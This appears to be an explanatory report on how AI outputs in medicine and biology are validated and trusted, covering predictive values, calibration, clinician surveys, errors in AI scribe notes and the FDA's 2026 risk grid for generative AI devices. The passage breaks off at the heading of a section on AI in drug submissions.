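# Validating and interpreting AI outputs for high-stakes biomedical decisions

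## What it means to trust an AI output in medicine and biology

Validating and interpreting the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine and biology means finding out whether they are reliable enough to act on. Validation tests whether a system performs well enough for its intended use, on data or patients that its developers did not use to build it. Interpretation is about whether a person can understand how the system reached its output. Both matter most in high-stakes decisions, where acting on a wrong output can seriously harm a patient or misdirect costly research.

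AI outputs in medicine and biology vary widely. A hospital's record system may turn a patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert a nurse when the score passes a threshold. An image-reading model marks a region of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as suspicious. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates free-text answers, suggests a drug and a dose from a case summary. A structure predictor predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, and a chemist may then use that shape to choose which compounds to make.

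These outputs go wrong in different ways. A biopsy can settle whether the marked region is cancer, and a laboratory experiment can check the protein's shape. The LLM's answer may have the right drug but the wrong dose. The risk score is different from the others, because a patient who stays well does not refute a stated risk of 20%. Four out of five such patients should stay well.

People who ask whether they can trust an AI output often conflate three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the other two. The first is whether the system is reliable on average for this use, the second is whether this particular output is right, and the third is whether the person looking at it can tell.

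### Reliability on average

Developers mostly report average reliability, and most of the measures depend on a threshold above which an output counts as positive (an alert, a marked region) and below which it counts as negative. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. A nurse who sees an alert does not yet know whether the patient has the condition, so she needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive outputs that are correct. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a guide to 32 such measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) regard PPV as more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity because it starts from the prediction, which the clinician already has.

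The gap between these figures can be very large. Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of patients have sepsis. The numbers are invented. In 10,000 patients they work out like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| No alert | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 alerts, 180 are correct, which is about 15.5%. More than five alerts in six are false, although the system performs exactly as advertised. The reason is that healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so that a tenth of the healthy is far more people than nine tenths of the sick. In general,

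PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

At a prevalence of 20%, the same system would have a PPV of about 69%. A PPV measured at one hospital therefore cannot be assumed to hold at another where the condition is rarer. A PPV of 15.5% is still useful because the alert has raised the probability of sepsis nearly eightfold, which may well justify a closer look at the patient, though hardly a dangerous treatment. Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, would be misleading here because it is 90% for this system but would be 98% for a system that never gave an alert.

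ADNEX, a real model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, shows the opposite pattern. Van Calster and colleagues examined its results in 894 women. With a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 of them, and 414 of those had a malignant tumour. Its PPV was 72%, even though its specificity was only 64%, well below that of the invented sepsis alert. The PPV was high because nearly half of the women had cancer.

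Any threshold is applied to predicted probabilities, which can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the condition above people who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among people given a probability of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome.

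A model can rank patients well and still state the wrong probabilities. Here is an invented model, tested on 1,000 patients:

| Stated risk | Patients | Patients with the outcome | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2% | 700 | 7 | 1% |

The AUROC is about 0.87, which is respectable, but every stated risk is double the true one. Halving the stated risks would fix the calibration without changing the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. Without that correction, a doctor who treats everyone above a 15% risk would treat 300 patients, 200 of whom have a true risk of only 10%.

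*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk, so at the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

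### From the average to the single patient

Calibration is also a property of groups. When a calibrated model gives a woman a 20% risk, she belongs to a group of similar women, a fifth of whom have the disease. But she belongs to many other groups too, and adding one more blood test to the model changes her group and therefore her risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it means that a patient has no single "true" risk against which to check the model's number.

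Models that discriminate well can still give the same patient very different risk estimates. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk of ovarian cancer. They created 594 variants by changing the modelling technique, the tumour measurement, the method for handling missing data and the hospitals supplying the data. They trained each variant on 100 random samples of patients, then applied every model to the same 100 women. On average the models discriminated very well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of estimates for a single woman spanned an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for one woman they spanned 0.99.

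Larger samples do not fix this. When the researchers kept the modelling choices fixed and varied only the sample, the spread at 10,000 patients was 0.04. The rest came from modelling choices that a user never sees, since a hospital buys only one of the 59,400 models. On average, 11% of the models put a given woman on the opposite side of the usual 10% threshold from the majority. The larger training sets were synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the pattern is not limited to one dataset.

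Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, also found that models with the same AUC can give one patient different risks. They used data from 6,087 patients with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, and built five models from the same six facts about each patient. Three of the models had an AUC of 0.84. For one patient, those three gave risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%. The threshold for suspecting a clot was 2%, so only the third model put the patient above it. Poor calibration explained part of the disagreement among the five models, but estimates differed even between models with similar calibration. The team scored the models on the same patients it had used to build them, which probably inflates the AUCs but does not account for the disagreement.

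Such models can still be useful. A rule that treats everyone above a threshold can do more good than harm across a thousand patients, even if an equally good model would have sorted some of them differently. But a good average result doesn't show that the prediction for any one patient is reliable.

### Whether the user can tell

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance, to show that users need more than average performance. If an explanation reveals that the classifier is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others, the user learns when to believe it, even though its performance has not changed. More worrying in a clinic is a system that is right 95% of the time but whose errors look just like its successes, because the user must either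 accept every output or check every one. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) accordingly defines appropriate trust as a user's ability to know when to trust a system and when not to.

The four outputs differ greatly in how easily people can check them. A radiologist can look at the marked region of the mammogram herself. A doctor can look up the dose that the LLM suggested, but a fluent wrong answer gives him little reason to. Nobody can verify a 20% risk of sepsis by looking at the patient. A chemist may work on a predicted structure for months before learning that part of it was wrong. Some methods attach an uncertainty estimate to each output, or withhold uncertain outputs and pass those cases to a person, but these methods also need testing.

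### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. A doctor can easily trust a system that is not trustworthy, or distrust one that is. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished screen design, which may win a user's confidence without making any prediction more accurate. They call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing for this by secretly making the system worse and seeing whether users' trust falls. If it does not, their trust was based on something other than performance.

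Both too much and too little trust in an AI output do harm. Too much produces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for assessing clinical decision support, notes that too little leads clinicians to dismiss outputs systematically, including good ones. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* therefore matters for setting the goal, since it reports agreement among specialists that only warranted trust should be promoted.

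Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for AI. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes the philosopher Hatherley's view that a clinician can rely on an algorithm, as one relies on a bridge, but cannot trust it as one trusts a colleague, because an algorithm has no commitments to break. Ferrario and colleagues reply that a clinician can still trust a medical algorithm in a weaker sense, by relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. This weaker sense is enough for practical purposes, and it bears directly on a hospital's decision about how much checking it can safely give up.

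### Two positions on what justifies use

People can trust a doctor because she has a record of correct diagnoses, or because she explains her reasoning and it holds up. For an AI system, validation supplies the record, and interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs, gives access to the reasoning. A system can have either without the other. A small decision tree is easy to follow but may be badly wrong about the patients in a particular hospital, while a neural network that nobody can follow may have passed every test.

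An AI system can also give reasons for a bad output, and even cite a real study. *Beyond Explainability*, a student essay on clinical ethics by Hackstadt, gives a second-hand account of a case from Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment. The patient's cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but Watson recommended a drug meant only for cancers that had, and cited a study showing that the drug worked.

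One view is that demonstrated performance is enough to justify using an AI output. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work, and on this view a thoroughly tested algorithm should need no more than that. Barreñada and colleagues argue similarly that a risk model is justified if using it benefits a population, however uncertain its estimate for any one person.

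The other position holds that users must also understand the reasons for an output. A clinician is responsible for the decision and has to discuss it with the patient, and knowing that the system is usually right does not let either of them judge whether it is right this time. Many clinicians seem to feel this way. In the acute-care survey reported in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights.

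That survey measures what raises trust, not whether the trust is warranted. Kelly argues in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* that explanations draw clinicians into using a system, while validation should decide whether a hospital deploys it. This division may be too neat, because it gives clinicians using a validated system no help in deciding whether to believe its latest output. Explanations would deserve a larger role if they helped people reject wrong outputs without also rejecting right ones, which experiments can test.

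## Where clinicians and researchers use AI today, and why mostly for low-stakes tasks

Doctors already use AI widely, mostly to read and write text. Recent figures for the United States come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The association (AMA), a professional body for American doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered the question about what they use AI for. They chose from a list of 17 uses, of which these were the most common:

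| Task | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summarising patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

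The use of AI to summarise research tripled in two years, while its use to help with diagnosis grew far more slowly.

*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), the AMA's news report on the survey, gives a use rate of 81%. That figure combines the 72% of respondents who named at least one use with the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The better estimate is therefore 72%, up from 48% in 2024. Even that may be too high, because the AMA does not state how it recruited respondents, and doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

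Doximity, an online network for American medical professionals that has its own AI tools, found a similar pattern among its members. It surveyed 3,151 physicians in two rounds, the first in March and April 2025 and the second from November 2025 to January 2026. Between rounds, the share using AI for literature search rose from 22% to 35%, and for voice-based documentation from 20% to 29%. The main tool for such documentation is the AI scribe, which records the doctor's conversation with the patient and drafts the visit note. Doximity warns that its sample does not represent all physicians. The survey covered 15 specialties but not radiology or pathology, whose doctors spend much of their day reading images.

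That omission hides an established exception, the use of AI in imaging. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 67 non-profit health systems in which imaging and radiology led the list of active or planned uses of AI, ahead of sepsis detection and AI scribes. Hospitals buy image-reading software for their radiologists, so it barely shows up in surveys of what doctors across all specialties use themselves.

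"Low-stakes" is also a doubtful label for literature search. In August and September 2025, Bagla and colleagues surveyed all 70 hospitalists (doctors who care for admitted patients) at a large academic hospital. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI, and 28 named OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. The hospital had not endorsed any of these tools. Among the AI users, 31 used it to list possible diagnoses, 31 to decide on tests or treatments, and 26 to help confirm a suspected diagnosis. Most used it for these purposes in fewer than a quarter of their cases. This is a small group at one hospital, but a doctor there who reports using AI to look things up could be using it to decide how to treat a patient.

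### What researchers hand over and what they keep

Biomedical researchers also use AI heavily for reading and writing. Benchling's *2026 Biotech AI Report* (2026) presents a research firm's November 2025 survey of about 100 biotechnology and pharmaceutical organisations. Benchling sells software to such organisations. The survey included only those already using AI, so the percentages describe early adopters. Of these, 76% used AI for literature review, 71% for predicting protein structures, 66% for scientific reporting and 58% for target identification (choosing the protein or gene that a new drug should act on). Fewer used it to design new molecules, analyse biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of the response to a drug), or predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. BioLiterate's *Annual Survey Report* (2026), a small self-published survey, shows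 a similar ranking, with 64% of its 70 respondents reporting AI use for literature review and documentation, 37% for drug discovery and molecular modelling, and 19% for clinical care.

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, used an AI interviewer to question 125 scientists. It recruited them through crowdworking platforms, and many worked outside biomedicine. They mostly used AI to review literature, write code and draft manuscripts, and mostly generated hypotheses and ran experiments themselves, although 91% wanted more AI help in their research. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews, while technical limits came up in 27%. Models have improved quickly since those interviews, so scientists may now hand over some of the tasks they kept then.

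### Why these tasks and not others

The obvious explanation is that mistakes in these tasks do little harm. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* provides some support for this. Of the 57 acute-care clinicians surveyed, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, 47% for deteriorating patients, and 44% for critically ill patients. The questions were hypothetical, but the same clinicians answered all of them, so differences between clinicians don't explain the fall in trust.

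Radiation oncology is harder to explain this way. Before radiotherapy, someone has to outline the nearby organs on the patient's scan so that the treatment plan can spare them. Auto-contouring software draws these outlines. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 professionals in the field, recruited through a medical physics mailing list and a professional meeting. Of the 68 who used AI, 60 used it for auto-contouring, 16 for treatment planning and only 10 for diagnosis or prognosis.

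A bad outline can lead to a damaging dose of radiation in a healthy organ, so the error is not low-stakes. But a specialist can check the outline against the anatomy on the scan and redraw it before treatment starts, whereas she can't check a prognosis this way. This suggests that ease of checking matters for adoption at least as much as low stakes, although the survey cannot settle the question. Auto-contouring also saves time, the commercial products are mature, and the profession has agreed standards for outlining normal organs. Any of these could explain its popularity.

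Image reading fits the same account, except that false alarms are easier to check for than missed findings. A radiologist can quickly examine a region that the software has marked, but to find out whether it has missed something, she must read the whole image as though the software were not there.

Researchers themselves cite ease of checking as a reason. Benchling says the leading uses of AI succeed because they are reliable and easy to validate. Target identification fits this explanation poorly, since a company may spend years on a drug before learning that it chose the wrong target. Companies may accept AI there because it only proposes candidates, which people then investigate. In Anthropic's interviews, an information security researcher complained that having to confirm every detail "kind of defeats the purpose" of using AI, and a mathematician found that checking took about as long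 as doing the work without it. The usefulness of AI therefore depends on how long checking takes compared with the time the AI saves.

Doctors care a great deal about liability. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, clear liability rules ranked highest, and 31% put them first. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 studies, likewise found that family physicians worried about who is legally accountable when AI is wrong. But liability cannot fully explain why clinicians and researchers use AI mostly for low-stakes tasks. Doctors are also accountable for the AI-drafted notes they sign, and Anthropic's scientists did the core of their work themselves although most had no patients who could sue them.

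Regulation explains even less of why AI is used mostly for low-stakes tasks. Image-reading software is the most established clinical use, even though it has to meet medical device rules. Many tools for notes and literature are easier to launch because they don't need the device clearance that diagnostic software often needs. Regulatory compliance came up in fewer than 10% of Anthropic's interviews, and only 7 of the 42 radiation oncology professionals who commented on barriers mentioned regulatory uncertainty.

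Convenience probably matters more. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 2.3 hours of documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, so a tool that shortens documentation is useful at almost every visit. Access matters too, because a doctor can open a literature tool on her own, but only the hospital can connect a sepsis score to the record system that supplies its data. The hospitalists whom Bagla and colleagues surveyed had no AI built into their records, so they were unlikely to report using it that way.

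The remaining explanation is a lack of validation evidence. In the AMA survey, 88% of respondents said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. AI scribes, however, spread without such evidence. The five academic centres that Rotenstein and colleagues studied began introducing scribes in June 2023, before the first randomised trials reported results in late 2025. Doctors seem to demand much less evidence when they expect to catch a tool's mistakes themselves.

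### What clinicians say they need in order to trust AI

The AMA's respondents ranked assurances about data privacy second only to validation, with 86% calling them important. They also gave high ratings to a designated channel for reporting problems, coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance, and smooth integration with the record system. Recommendations from colleagues and leaders mattered less. When the AMA asked what evidence they look for before using a tool, half of the 422 who answered chose peer-reviewed literature, and 40% chose American clinical trials. Respondents' second regulatory priority, after liability, was monitoring of tools already in use, including reports of harm.

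Clinicians also want to keep control of the decision and see the reasons for a recommendation. In the acute-care study, 11 clinicians compared mock alerts about changing a patient's intravenous fluid. Ten preferred opting in to the change to opting out of it, and seven preferred a recommendation with a link to the evidence. Of the 42 radiation oncology professionals who wrote about barriers, 16 asked for more transparency and 13 mentioned validation and quality checks.

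The needs people describe do not always explain whether they use a tool. Sohn and colleagues found that AI users and non-users reported similar trust in AI and understanding of it, but users reported larger time savings and a better fit with their work. This comparison is weak because there were only 12 non-users. Across all 80 respondents, however, trust correlated about as strongly with perceived time savings (0.57) as with understanding (0.51). People may therefore trust a tool because it saves time, without anyone having checked whether its error rate justifies that trust.

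### How much time AI scribes save

AI scribes are a good test of whether time savings justify that trust, because researchers have measured both the benefits and the errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two commercial scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The two-month trial ended in January 2025. Compared with the usual-care group, physicians using Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5%, while those using DAX showed no significant change. Both scribe groups reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. They used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so using one at every visit might save more time.

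A second randomised trial took place at UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, it lasted 24 weeks and included 66 clinicians. It used a stepped-wedge design, so all the clinicians eventually got the tool, but at randomly assigned times, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day and work exhaustion also fell, with no loss of note quality.

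Rotenstein and colleagues had far more data but did not randomise clinicians. They compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per 8 hours of scheduled patient care and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Their time on records outside working hours did not change significantly. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

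Studies that claim larger benefits from AI scribes have weaker designs. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the burnout rate among 263 clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall the scribe caused. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence on scribes is of limited certainty. Most of the research covers two commercial products, and the pooled results don't rule out the possibility that scribes would fail to reduce burnout in a new setting.

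Checking AI output also offsets some of the time it saves. In the simulated visits of *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. Visits were shorter on average with a scribe, but the difference was not statistically significant, and clinicians needed extra time to review and edit the draft.

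### Errors in AI-written notes

That review is necessary because physicians in Lukac and colleagues' study reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. They also reported one mild adverse event. These are the physicians' own impressions, so they leave out any errors the physicians missed.

Studies can find errors in LLM-written clinical notes by comparing each note with what was said. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation of such notes by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. The rate of hallucinations, or statements with no basis in the original data, was 1.47%, and the omission rate was 3.45%. Of the hallucinations, 44% were serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or management.

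If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and 44% of those hallucinations are serious, about one sentence in 155 contains a serious hallucination. A note of 30 sentences would then have about an 18% chance of containing at least one, assuming the errors fell independently. This illustrates how sentence-level errors add up, but it is not an estimate for any scribe on sale, because the evaluation covered 18 experimental set-ups rather than one finished product. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that every system tested produced imperfect summaries, but the number of errors varied widely between systems.

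Some of the errors are easy to overlook. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that uses video as well as sound to record a patient's medicines. In simulated medication histories, it got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong. One error turned an allergy to prawns into no known allergies. Others replaced the drug combination dutasteride/tamsulosin with solifenacin/tamsulosin, which looks just as plausible on the page.

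A clinician can also lack the information needed to spot an error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes in simulated visits with an interpreter, who made 20 errors. One scribe included 11 of them in the note, including eight of the ten made in interpreting what the patient said. The other included 12, including all ten of those. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language hears only the interpreter's version, so the note will match her memory of the visit even where the note is wrong.

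AI-written notes are harder to check than AI-drawn outlines on a scan. The doctor can read an invented sentence, but has to remember the visit to notice an omission. Chan and colleagues found that this burden of checking recurs in research on generative AI in primary care, as does uncertainty about who counts as the note's author.

### Unsupported citations in AI literature answers

Answers from literature tools need a different kind of check. Bagla and colleagues explain that OpenEvidence uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of medical sources and an LLM writes an answer using both the results and what it learned in training. Retrieved documents are a better basis for an answer than training alone, but they don't guarantee that a cited paper supports the sentence it is attached to. The paper's claim may be weaker, or its findings may apply to different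 patients, as in the Watson for Oncology case.

To check such an answer, a doctor has to open the paper, find the relevant result, and compare the study's patients with her own. That takes much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and checking seems less necessary when the answer cites respectable journals. The AMA, Doximity, and Bagla and colleagues counted how many clinicians use AI for this kind of work, but none measured how often the citations support the answers. Their figures are therefore not evidence of accuracy, and neither is OpenEvidence's own estimate, reported by O'Reilly, that 40% of American doctors use its tool daily. In Doximity's survey, 71% of doctors named accuracy and reliability as a concern, the most common one in all 15 specialties, yet they used AI most for literature search.

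## Deciding how much evidence a use needs

The accuracy a literature tool needs depends on what the doctor does with its answer. A doctor can tolerate an occasional error in an explanation of how a drug works, but not in a chemotherapy dose. A hospital or laboratory therefore has to decide what it will use a system for before it can decide how much evidence to demand.

Deciding how much evidence a use needs requires writing down the intended use: the task, the users, the patients, the setting, and what happens after the output appears. For the invented sepsis alert, a hospital might write that it prompts a ward nurse to examine an adult patient within half an hour. If the hospital later connects the same alert to an automatic antibiotic order, that new use needs much stronger evidence because most of the alerts are false.

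The written description of the use must also match how people use the tool. Bagla and colleagues surveyed hospitalists who used a literature tool to choose tests and treatments, so evidence that it finds the right papers would not be enough to support that use. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can also change how regulators treat a product, even when the technology stays the same.

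Once the use is written down, the evidence it needs depends mainly on how much the output influences the decision and how much harm a wrong output would cause.

### The FDA's risk grid for generative AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has built a proposal around these two considerations. It published the proposal on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices that use AI to produce new content such as text. On the paper's web page, the FDA says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that it proposes no change of policy.

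The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and it has four levels:

1. giving non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score
2. directing action, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care
3. taking action under a clinician's supervision
4. acting fully autonomously.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

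*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get such devices to market, describes the FDA's examples of lower- and higher-risk uses. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin are both high-risk, even though the software only gives information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

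Developers cannot lower a function's grade by rewording its output. The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation does not make it less directive. A conversation can also move from general information to telling the patient what to do, so the FDA would assess how realistic conversations develop. It is considering whether functions for patients are riskier than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA has a similar question about generalists using tools in a specialist's field.

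Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, more autonomy means less oversight and so a higher probability that a wrong output does harm. This is a useful way to read the independence axis, but a grade based on intended oversight can understate the risk. A "non-directive" risk score determines the decision if a busy doctor always follows it, and supervision adds little if the supervisor approves everything. A hospital that grades a use should therefore look at what its staff do with the output as well as what the developer intended.

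### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA would expect more evidence for functions that rank higher on both axes. Developers would start with benchmark tests of the finished device, covering up to ten elements such as clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. They would then confirm its performance in clinical conditions, for which the FDA lists five methods. The last column of this table, which is not from the FDA, gives limits that follow from each method's design.

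| Form | What the developer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Runs the device on data from real past patients | How users respond to the output |
| Shadow deployment (a silent trial) | Runs it on live cases and hides the outputs from those giving care | How users respond to the output |
| Standardised patient interactions | Has trained actors present cases to it | Situations that the cases leave out |
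| Clinician adjudication | Has clinicians judge its outputs on real cases, with or without blinding | Errors that the clinicians would make too |
| Prospective study | Follows patients as the device is used, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Innolitics lists these forms in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure, and the FDA accepts that not every device needs a prospective study. A form further down the table does not simply replace the ones above it, because they can measure different things. Clinician adjudication measures agreement with expert opinion, whereas a retrospective evaluation can compare an output with what later happened to the patient, such as a confirmed heart attack.

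Some forms of evidence also suit conversational devices badly. Old records do not contain answers to the questions a chatbot would have asked, and patients in a silent trial cannot converse with a system whose replies are hidden. For these devices, tests with actors playing patients may provide better evidence than either method, even though the cases are artificial.

Many generated answers have no single correct answer to compare them with. The FDA suggests measuring them against the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or against a median clinician in practice. The choice matters because a device could match the median clinician and still fall well short of an expert panel.

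### Objections to the FDA's proposal

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but argues that the FDA has given no consistent basis for placing a device on them. Two companies might grade similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard for deciding who was right. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that small differences in grade will bring large differences in regulatory burden, leading companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. However, clear criteria tend to create the sharp boundaries that the Chamber wants to avoid. Worked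 examples would help make grading more consistent without making the boundaries much sharper.

The Chamber also opposes treating every function for patients as riskier, because a tool that gathers information for a patient to discuss at a later appointment is much safer than one that tells her to change her medication now. This point is fair and fits the FDA's own reasoning, since the risk in both cases depends on whether someone competent sees the output before it can do harm. The Chamber also objects to the FDA's plan to assess a device's "competency", as medicine does with doctors, because the word suggests a general ability that tests of particular tasks cannot establish.

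The FDA also leaves open how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes this gap and adds that the grid does not show whether a function is a medical device at all, or how its grades relate to the three existing device classes. Lenz argues that developers need to set pass marks before they test, and the FDA does not discuss how they should derive these for a system with such varied outputs. Developers can therefore use the grid to compare how much evidence different uses need, but not yet to decide when they have enough.

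Hospitals and doctors are more concerned with who has to produce the evidence. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is reasonable for most testing. But positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common a condition is, which a developer cannot know for every ward, so hospitals will still have to do some of the testing.

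It is also unclear whether the FDA could carry out the proposal under current law. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. Lenz thinks evaluation before release fits existing processes, and only the monitoring afterwards may need new powers. The FDA deliberately left the question open. The head of its digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, but Covington warns this could take months or years.

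### When a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation

American law already exempts some software that advises clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is not a medical device, and so needs no FDA clearance, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
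- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance, updated in January 2026, explains how it applies the exemption. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces and directs it, and whether she can review the basis of the recommendation herself.

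The last condition is the most demanding. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and shows the doctor the patient's kidney function, the relevant guideline and the rule that links them. She can work through the same steps and accept or reject the result. If a neural network recommended the lower dose after processing 200 test results, listing them all would not help her, because she still could not see how they led to the recommendation. In the Watson for Oncology case, the doctor at least had a cited study to check.

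This condition has the advantage of leaving the decision with someone who can defend it. But it requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis, and a clinician who is able to may not do so. In an emergency, even a clear explanation may be useless because nobody has time to read it.

The exemption also differs from the risk grid in that none of its four conditions concerns the severity of harm, although the FDA can regulate exempted software if it finds the software reasonably likely to cause serious harm. A recommendation with grave consequences can therefore fall outside device regulation as long as the clinician can review its basis. Arnold & Porter note that the discussion paper leaves the existing policy on decision support unchanged and that the two frameworks do not match exactly. A product's exemption does not give a hospital evidence that it works, because the developer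 did not have to show the FDA any test results.

### The FDA's framework for AI in drug submissions

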